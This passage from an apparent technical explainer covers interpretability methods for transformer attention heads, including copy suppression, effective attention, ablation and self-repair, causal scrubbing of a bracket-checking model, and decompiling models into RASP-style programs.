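where `prediction` is an s-op computed by earlier layers. When McDougall and colleagues used the vector for a predicted token as the query, the same token had the highest score as a key for 95.72% of the vocabulary. On the sentences about Mary and John, this rule leads to "Mary", just as the name movers' rule does.

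Newer work finds similar heads in other models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied three language models on sentences in which one name occurs twice and the other name is the correct completion. In each model it selected the head that did most to make the model prefer the correct name:

| Model size (parameters) | Attention to repeated name | Direct effect on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.934 | -6.22 |
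| 410 million | 0.336 | -2.10 |
| 1 billion | 0.527 | -7.27 |

All three heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit. The head in the largest model has the strongest effect, although it attends to the name much less than the head in the smallest model. (Logits may not be on the same scale in different models.)

Suppression also occurs in a model trained on a task that has a RASP program. In some of Urdshals and Urdshals's list-sorting models, two heads attend to the same numbers, but one copies them while the other suppresses them, slightly adjusting the copying head's output. The two heads work in parallel, whereas in GPT-2 suppressing heads come after copying heads and can respond to their predictions. Both sorting heads would match the same selector, although only the copying head writes the answer.

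### Different maps with the same output

Heads with different maps can also produce the same output. With values 1, 2 and 3, the attention rows (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) both give 2. On a three-letter input, `select(indices, 1, ==)` and its negation predict these two rows, and aggregating `indices + 1` with either of them returns [2, 2, 2]. A four-letter input distinguishes the two programs, because the first still returns 2 at every position while the negation returns 8/3.

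*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early demonstration by Jain and Wallace (2019) that very different attention weights can lead to identical predictions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) explains when such alternative weights must exist.

Let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors the head can move, W_O W_V x_j, one for each position. If *a* is a row of the attention map, the head's output for that row is aT. Adding a list of changes *c* to the weights makes no difference if the changes cancel in the output:

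```
(a + c)T = aT + cT = aT     if cT = 0
```

For values 1, 2 and 3, adding any multiple of (1, -2, 1) to a row of attention weights leaves the output unchanged, because 1 - 4 + 3 = 0. Adding half of this vector to (0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), and adding a fifth gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). All three rows produce an output of 2.

The changes that cancel form the null space of T. Its dimension is *n* minus the rank of T, the number of independent directions among the *n* moved vectors. The rank cannot exceed the length of the head's value vectors, d_v, because everything the head moves passes through them. The null space therefore has at least *n* - d_v dimensions. An attention row must still sum to 1 after the change, which removes at most one more:

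```
independent changes ≥ n - d_v - 1
```

If d_v is 64, alternative weights must exist for inputs of 66 tokens or more. The new weights also have to be positive. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change keeps them that way.

Exact one-hot rows can be exceptions because attention weights cannot be negative. With values 1, 2 and 3, the row (1, 0, 0) is the only one that gives 1, because any other row gives more. In general, another row can give the same output as a one-hot row only if the selected value is a weighted average of the others. Of the two programs at the start of this section, `reverse` requires exactly the `flip` map if each letter has its own dimension, because no letter in "hey" is then an average of the other two. `mirror` allows other maps because its middle row selects the index 1, which is the average of 0 and 2.

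### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of each attention row that does not affect the output. They project the row onto the null space of T and subtract the result from the row, which leaves the effective attention.

For values 1, 2 and 3, the attention maps (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which is proportional to the values and looks like neither map. A selector's predicted map therefore has to go through the same projection, using the trained head's values, before it is compared with the head's effective attention. Two maps have the same effective attention exactly when they produce the same output, so this comparison shows whether the selector would have produced the same output vectors as the trained head.

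The language model BERT has value vectors of length 64. Brunner and colleagues found that its raw and effective attention were identical on inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and became less similar as inputs grew to 128 tokens. Heads in the middle layers appeared to attend strongly to [SEP], a token that separates sentences, but most of this attention had no effect on the output.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared effective attention with raw attention on five language tasks. Effective attention to [SEP] and punctuation was usually much weaker than raw attention, but attention to [CLS], the token at the start of the input, was about the same. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the estimated share of maps dominated by vertical stripes, which usually come from such special tokens, was 27.9% for raw attention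 and 11.5% for effective attention.

One objection is that effective weights, unlike attention weights, can be negative or greater than 1, and a row need not sum to 1. For example, with values 1, 2 and -1, the row (0, 1, 0) becomes (1/3, 2/3, -1/3). Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, consider such weights hard to interpret and propose "efficient attention", which removes only changes that leave the row's sum unchanged. With values 1, 2 and 3, it turns both (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

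Naim and Asher also give a proof that efficient attention is never negative, but the proof is wrong. With the same three values, the row (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) becomes about (0.76, 0.33, -0.09). Efficient attention can also mislead when it is positive, because it makes a head that attends only to the middle key look as if it attends equally to every key.

### Whether a head could produce the alternatives

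Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues ignore how heads produce their maps. Taking the logarithm of an attention map recovers the scores, apart from a constant added to each row. Since scores are dot products of queries and keys, the rank of the score matrix cannot exceed the length of the key vectors, usually 64. The head therefore cannot produce a map that would need a higher rank, even if that map would give the same output.

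In one experiment, researchers trained a one-layer model to classify film reviews. They then took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative attention maps for each that gave the same output. Every alternative map required a rank above the limit.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Bhardwaj and colleagues built the alternatives from random combinations of changes, and random matrices almost always have a high rank. Simple alternatives can be easy to produce. If three keys are the single numbers 0, 1 and 0, a query of 10 gives attention weights of almost exactly (0, 1, 0), and a query of -10 gives almost exactly (1/2, 0, 1/2). Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights can still be non-unique, though less often than the null-space argument suggests. For a comparison with RASP, the important alternatives are those that follow another simple selector,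 and these often need only a few key dimensions.

The discussion so far concerns one input at a time. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) shows that outputs on several well-chosen inputs can reveal a head's attention rule. For a single head, the procedure first feeds in each vector alone, so that vector gets a weight of 1 and the output is its value. Once the values are known, the output on a longer input gives equations that only one attention map satisfies, and the logarithms of its weights give the scores. The procedure requires a full-rank value matrix, which a typical language model head lacks because its value vectors have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream.

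Some differences remain invisible on any input, such as the presence of two heads with the same scores and exactly opposite value matrices.

### Equal values in a counting head

In a counting head, different maps can produce the same output even on very short inputs, because many keys have equal values. On "§aab", the predicted row for the first "a" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Moving the weight on the second "a" to the first gives (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0). If both "a" tokens have the same value vector, the output does not change, but the IoU between the two rows is only 0.50.

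With the values in the RASP program, even more attention rows give the same output. The s-op `light0` is 1 at § and 0 everywhere else, so even the row (1/3, 0, 0, 2/3), which puts no weight on either "a" and 2/3 on "b", gives 1/3 and therefore the correct count of 2. All three rows have an effective attention of (1/3, 0, 0, 0).

The head still has to compare tokens, since the weight on § must change with the count, but how it divides the remaining weight has no effect on its output. A score can account for this by summing the weights of keys with equal values in both the trained and predicted maps. With the two "a"s combined, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) both become (1/3, 2/3, 0), and the IoU rises to 1. This requires checking first that the values are equal, because two "a"s have different values if the head also moves their positions or information that earlier layers added about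 the surrounding tokens.

### Weighting the map by what it moves

A simpler adjustment is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it moves:

```
contribution(i, j) = A[i][j] × |W_O W_V x_j|
```

A key with a weight of 0.8 and a moved vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a key with a weight of 0.2 and a moved vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. Sun and Marasović note that Kobayashi and colleagues, who proposed this measure in 2020, also found that [SEP] and punctuation contributed little in BERT. But unlike effective attention, the measure gave little importance to [CLS].

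According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), attention weights alone measure contributions correctly only if all the moved vectors are about equally long and point in the same direction as the output. Including the vectors' lengths in the measure removes the first condition but not the second. The paper finds that value vectors point in many different directions relative to the output, so their contributions can reinforce or cancel each other.

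Lengths also have no sign, so a copying head and a suppressing head can have the same length-weighted map. Direct feature attribution, for example to the logit of the correct answer, keeps the sign. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) uses it to study prompts that teach a task through examples. Some heads support the correct answer, and others, which the paper calls cancellers, oppose it. Cancellers attend less to the example answers than supporting heads do, by 9 to 17 percentage points, and more to the formatting text at the start of the prompt. Yet in 20 of 27 cases, the cancellers' effect on the answer came mainly from the examples and the question.

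### Reading the values from the weights

The weights also show what a head does with each token it attends to. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the matrix that turns the final vectors into logits. The product

```
W_U W_O W_V W_E
```

is a table with a column for each source token and a row for each output token. Each cell is the amount that full attention to the source token adds to the output token's logit, leaving out layer normalization. If the second argument of `aggregate` is `tokens`, the diagonal should be strongly positive, and for a suppressing head it should be strongly negative. If the argument is `indices`, the table should show no clear pattern, and a researcher should replace W_E with the position embeddings.

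Language models have too many tokens for anyone to read the whole table, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues, which suggest copying, appeared in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model. But a head whose table has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens when it attends to them. Checking the diagonal avoids this problem.

McDougall and colleagues got their figure of 84.70% by checking the table's diagonal, using the output of the first feed-forward network instead of the raw embeddings. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases, so the table was a good guide to the head's behaviour.

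The table suits heads that write directly to the model's output. In the RASP program for counting, the head's output goes to a feed-forward network, and in other programs it goes to a later head. For a later head, the table should use that head's query or key matrix instead of W_U.

### Swapping values under a fixed map

An experiment can test the values directly. Elhage and colleagues describe running a model once to save its attention maps, then running it again with those maps held fixed. During the second run, a researcher can replace one value vector with a vector from another input.

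Suppose a head matches `flip` on "hey", so that position 0 reads from position 2. Replacing the value vector at position 2 separates the two programs:

| New value vector | What changes | `reverse` at position 0 | `mirror` at position 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original "y") | nothing | y | 2 |
| "p" from "hep" | token | p | 2 |
| "y" from "hye" | position | y | 1 |

If the head's output changes in both tests, the output carries both kinds of information. The replacement strings have the same length as the original because a second-layer value vector may also contain the length. The swap shows what information reaches the query position, but testing whether later layers use it requires ablation or pattern replacement.

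McDougall and colleagues ran a related test on their suppressing head. They left its attention map unchanged but kept only the part of each moved vector that lowers the attended token's logit. This preserved 81.1% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, so most of that effect comes from suppression.

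## Testing whether later layers use the attended information

A head can attend to the right positions and move the right values without affecting the model's answer. Later layers may not use the head's output, or they may receive the same information through another path.

Suppose a researcher trains a reversal model only on five-letter strings. A first-layer head attends equally to every position and passes on the length, as expected from the RASP program. The program uses the length to compute `length - indices - 1`, the position each output letter comes from. But if every string has five letters, this is always 4 minus the position's own index, which a feed-forward network can compute from the position alone. The model can therefore do without the head, even though the head matches its selector and passes on the right value.

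A sharp attention pattern doesn't show that a head matters. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two of its first-layer heads concentrated their attention about equally, but only one had a large effect when removed.

Many attention heads in language models can be removed with little effect on a given task. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of every head in four Llama 3 models by a trainable number between 0 and 1. They trained these gates twice, with slight pressure to keep heads the first time and to remove them the second. A head that is kept the first time and removed the second makes little difference to the task. This was true of 63.0% of heads on syntax questions, 64.6% on common-sense questions and 39.0% on mathematics.

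Which heads seemed useful also depended on the training run. On the syntax task, at most 1.5% of a model's heads were helpful in all ten runs, but around 70% were helpful in at least one. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task.

### Three kinds of intervention

Ablation replaces a head's whole output with a vector of zeros, the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on an unrelated input (resample ablation). If the model's accuracy falls, the model was using something the head provided, but the fall doesn't show whether the head's choice of positions mattered.

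Pattern replacement changes only the map. The head keeps its own value vectors and averages them with the weights of the predicted map P:

```
r_i = Σ_j P[i][j] v_j
```

If the model still answers correctly, the selector is an adequate substitute for the trained map. An idle head would pass this test too, so a researcher also needs to ablate the head and to try a map that is clearly wrong. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a uniform causal map for a similar purpose, which removes the head's selection of positions while its values continue to flow. (This does not work for uniform selectors such as the one in `length`.) The combinations suggest different explanations:

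| Head ablated | Predicted map | Wrong map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| errors | no change | errors | the model uses the head, and the selector captures what it needs |
| errors | errors | errors | the model uses the head, but needs something the selector leaves out |
| errors | no change | no change | the model uses the head's output, but not its choice of positions |
| no change | no change | errors | the head adds little, but a wrong map makes it add something harmful |
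| no change | no change | no change | the head is idle, or other components compensate for it |

The matching rule may still be right if the result matches the second row. For example, the feed-forward network of the counting head with a weight of 0.40 on § relied on graded weights, so the exact map would have produced the wrong count.

The third kind of intervention swaps activations that the program treats as interchangeable. In the reversal program, the first head passes on only the input's length. If we replace its output on "hey" with its output on "cat", the model should still return "yeh".

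Replacing the output of the head that computes length on "hey" with its output on "hope" should change the model's answer. With a length of 4, `opp_index` becomes [3, 2, 1] instead of [2, 1, 0]. Position 0 then has no matching key, position 1 should return "y", and position 2 should return "e". If the model still returns "yeh", later layers are getting the length from somewhere else. This test is more informative than ablation because the program predicts a particular wrong answer.

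Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts, develops this idea into a general method. It treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations can be resampled without changing the network's behaviour. The researcher resamples those activations many times and measures how much performance remains.

### Self-repair

Ablating a head may have little effect even when the model uses it, because later components can change their output to compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over part of their role. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour for entire attention layers. It occurs even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise explain the compensation.

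Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They define

```
self-repair = change in logit - change in direct effect
```

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.

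Many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models showed self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the effect comes from the final layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything else in the stream counts for more. If no other component responds, the change is

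```
change in logit = (S/S′ - 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect
```

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure.

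Another part comes from components that counteract the head. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 can have the same effect, since it has less to suppress once another head stops copying.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this kind of compensation is always present, rather than starting only when a component is ablated. In the example, the neuron always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head adds, and ablation exposes this existing relationship.

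Some components become important only after others are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds them by ablating the main components first and then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining one has grown. If ablating a head causes a loss of 0.1 logits in the intact model but 1.4 after the main head is ablated, the first head is probably a backup. In 11 of 12 test cases, this growth agreed with the repair measured by intervention. The method extends the group ablation described earlier by removing the need to guess which heads belong to the group.

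The choice of ablation also affects the test. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalization scale fell for 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed during the test.

These measurements cover only what heads write directly to the output. The head that finds the length in a reversal program affects the output through another head, and self-repair along such indirect paths is less well understood. For that head, the swap between "hey" and "hope" would be a better test than the logit formula.

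### The bracket checker

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The model has three layers with two heads each and no causal mask. It gives its answer at a start token. One first-layer head attends roughly equally to the current position and everything after it, which resembles the selector in this program:

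```
after = select(indices, indices, >=);
share = aggregate(after, 1 if tokens=="(" else 0);
```

A string is balanced if `share` is 1/2 at the first bracket (the count test) and at most 1/2 at every other bracket (the nesting test). For "())(", `share` is [1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1], so the string passes the count test but fails the nesting test, because nothing closes the last bracket.

According to the hypothesis, feed-forward networks compute the test results from these shares. One head in each of the two remaining layers then carries the result of the count test to the start token. Another head in the last layer carries the result of the nesting test.

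To check this, the researchers chose a string and ran each of these three heads on a different random string that agreed with the original on the relevant test. They ran everything else that feeds the output on an unrelated string. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still classify the original string correctly.

They scored each version by the share of the loss it recovered, where 100% is the intact model and 0% is the model with its answers shuffled between strings. The last row of the table is a guess that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability of balance, the proportion in the data. Its figures follow from that proportion:

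| Hypothesis tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads carry the count and nesting tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but the count test also requires "(" first | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Same, with the count coming from the first-layer head | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Second row, with nesting tested separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Same, allowing for attention to earlier positions | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
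| Detailed claims about both tests together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |

The high-level claims scored highest, at 88% and 93%. The detailed account of the nesting test scored lower, partly because the first-layer head is not an exact selector. It puts some weight on earlier positions, and including that weight in the account raised the score from 77% to 84%. The evaluation is also harsh at this level of detail because it draws a separate string for every position, and a single misleading signal among up to 40 can make the model reject a balanced string.

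One of the researchers later pointed out that the final hypothesis has a higher loss than a constant guess. The percentages of loss recovered look better than they should because they are measured from a very poor baseline. The intact model is extremely confident, so shuffling its answers produces a loss of 4.30, and even a constant guess recovers 87% of that. The final hypothesis has a high loss because it makes confident mistakes, but it still gets 82% of strings right, compared with 74% for the constant guess, so it does capture something about the model.

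The third row gives the most direct evidence on whether later layers use what the first head collects. When the researchers replaced that head's output on the paths to the count heads with its output from a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%. They consider the difference significant, but most of the 88% evidently does not depend on this connection. Many strings that fail one of the two tests also fail the other, so the nesting head could supply much of the answer alone.

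A more detailed hypothesis can score better for the wrong reason. When the researchers took different parts of the nesting head's input from different strings, the score rose from 77% to 84%. The mixing had diluted misleading signals that would have remained if all the parts had come from one string. They rejected this improvement as evidence because a hypothesis that allows the parts to be swapped separately also allows them to be swapped together, and it should hold up under both kinds of swap.

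Redwood Research also tested the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer language model without feed-forward networks. In this account, the induction heads get their keys from a previous-token head and their queries and values directly from the tokens. Restricting only the values to their source in this account preserved 90% of the heads' benefit. The figure was 79% for restricting only the keys, 51% for only the queries, and 35% for all three together.

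The heads were using information that reached them by other routes. A revised account reached 86% by including information from the last three positions and from first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. A plain two-selector program would have matched the most visible attention patterns in this model but missed most of what made the induction heads useful.

### Replacing heads with programs

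Hayes, Li and Andreas carried out pattern replacement on a much larger scale. Their programs are Python functions that receive only the text and return an attention map. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote most of them after seeing examples of each head's strongest attention weights. By the IoU measure, Hayes and colleagues report a mean score for the best program of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. (Their appendix gives lower means for the first two, 61% and 67%.)

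They then replaced the heads' maps with the programs' maps, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Replacing heads with higher IoU generally raised perplexity less.

Two controls help interpret this figure. Using programs from the wrong category, such as a syntactic program for a head that attends to the first token, raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. Setting the heads' outputs to zero raised it far less. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, zeroing was still worse than using programs from the correct category at every level tested, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been altered.

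Hayes and colleagues offer the explanation that many of the heads they replaced first are attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token and so contribute almost nothing to the model. This behavior also gives the heads high IoU scores, because a program that always attends to the first token is enough to predict their attention maps.

This probably also explains why the wrong programs were so harmful. A head at rest adds little because the first token's value vector adds little. A wrong map makes the head collect values from other tokens and write them into the residual stream, where later layers don't normally receive them. A program must keep the head at rest to avoid this harm, but avoiding it doesn't show that later layers use anything the head collects. Comparing the programs with zeroed heads is therefore the stricter test, and the programs pass it most clearly for heads further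 down the list.

In TinyLlama, as in GPT-2, the program that best fit a head was usually written for a different head. This was true of 99.9% of heads. About one head out of 704 was best fit by its own program, which is about as many as choosing programs at random would produce. Using the best program instead of the head's own raised the mean IoU from 0.28 to 0.67.

Several things contribute to this result. Many heads have nearly the same attention map, so one good program for attending to the first token can fit hundreds of them. The programs written for individual heads had only one round of revision and were often poor. Searching hundreds of candidates also raises the best score by itself.

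### Pruning a model down to its program

Huang and colleagues use causal tests to find the program itself. Translating a model into D-RASP produces a program with every possible connection, most of which the model may not need. Their method attaches a trainable gate to each connection. A closed gate sets a selector's scores to zero, makes the selector depend only on the key, or replaces an input to a feed-forward network with a constant. Training rewards closed gates but penalizes departures from the original model's predictions.

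Huang and colleagues repeat this with different penalties to get programs of different lengths, then take the shortest program whose match accuracy is at least 90%. The threshold is a judgement call, and it allows a program to differ from the model on up to one input in ten.

Unlike comparing attention maps, this procedure discards idle heads automatically, since closing their gates does not hurt the model's performance. The pruned model also uses a fixed scale in place of layer normalization. This prevents one kind of self-repair, in which the model compensates for a missing component by amplifying the rest.

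The result is a sufficient program, but it may leave out some of what the original model does. If two routes carry the same information, pruning may keep either one. Pruning ten models trained to find the most frequent letter left seven different sets of connections, but all ten models simplified to the same program.

The models trained on strings shorter than 50 tokens or so, and the researchers tested them on lengths of up to 150. For each task they kept the model that did best on the longer strings:

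| Tasks | Handles longer inputs? | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | yes | 9 of 14 |
| Formal languages | no | 0 of 3 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repeated symbols. Among the formal languages, the fixed scale caused all five failures in models that handled longer inputs, as with the brackets nested up to three deep.

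The models that generalized to longer inputs were mostly, but not always, the ones that could be decompiled. Each task had ten models, trained with different random seeds. On the task of copying strings with unique letter pairs, three models generalized but the method could not decompile them. On the task of finding the majority bit in each of three interleaved sequences, the method decompiled two models, although none of the ten generalized.

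The researchers could not always decompile a model that performed well within the training range. After 1,400 training steps, a model that copied strings without repeated tokens was right on 99.9% of strings of training length and 81.0% of those with 101 to 150 tokens, but they could not decompile it. They could decompile the finished model, which was right on 99.1% of the longest strings.

### Inputs beyond the training range

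A program could fail to match a model on long inputs because the model behaves erratically there. So Huang and colleagues took six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at training lengths but poor on longer strings, and required the programs to match them only at training lengths. Three could now be decompiled. For the other three, there was still almost no agreement after fixing the normalization scale, so these models apparently solved even inputs of training length in a way the method can't capture.

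The three new programs stopped matching their models on longer strings, so they did not explain why the models failed there. A test that uses only familiar inputs can confirm that a program describes how a model gets its answers on those inputs, even if the model does something else on other inputs.

The bracket-checker results have a similar limit. The researchers scored their hypotheses only on randomly generated strings, where the model was 99.99% accurate, and left out the deliberately difficult strings that were also in its training data. The model was less accurate on those, and its heads may play different roles on them.

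Hayes and colleagues wrote their programs using simple children's stories, then tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics and social situations. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads with programs did not significantly reduce accuracy. But deleting the same heads preserved accuracy almost as well, until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Over that range, we can't tell from these benchmarks whether a program generalizes or does nothing useful.

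Pattern replacement can help locate the fault in a model that fails on longer inputs. Suppose a reversal model makes mistakes at 150 letters and its second head spreads its attention too widely. If the exact `flip` map restores the right answers, later layers can still use the letters the head delivers, and the fault lies in the attention weights. If the mistakes remain, the values or the later layers are also at fault. When Friedman and colleagues hardened the lookup head of their bracket models, the models did slightly better at unfamiliar depths, as in the first case.
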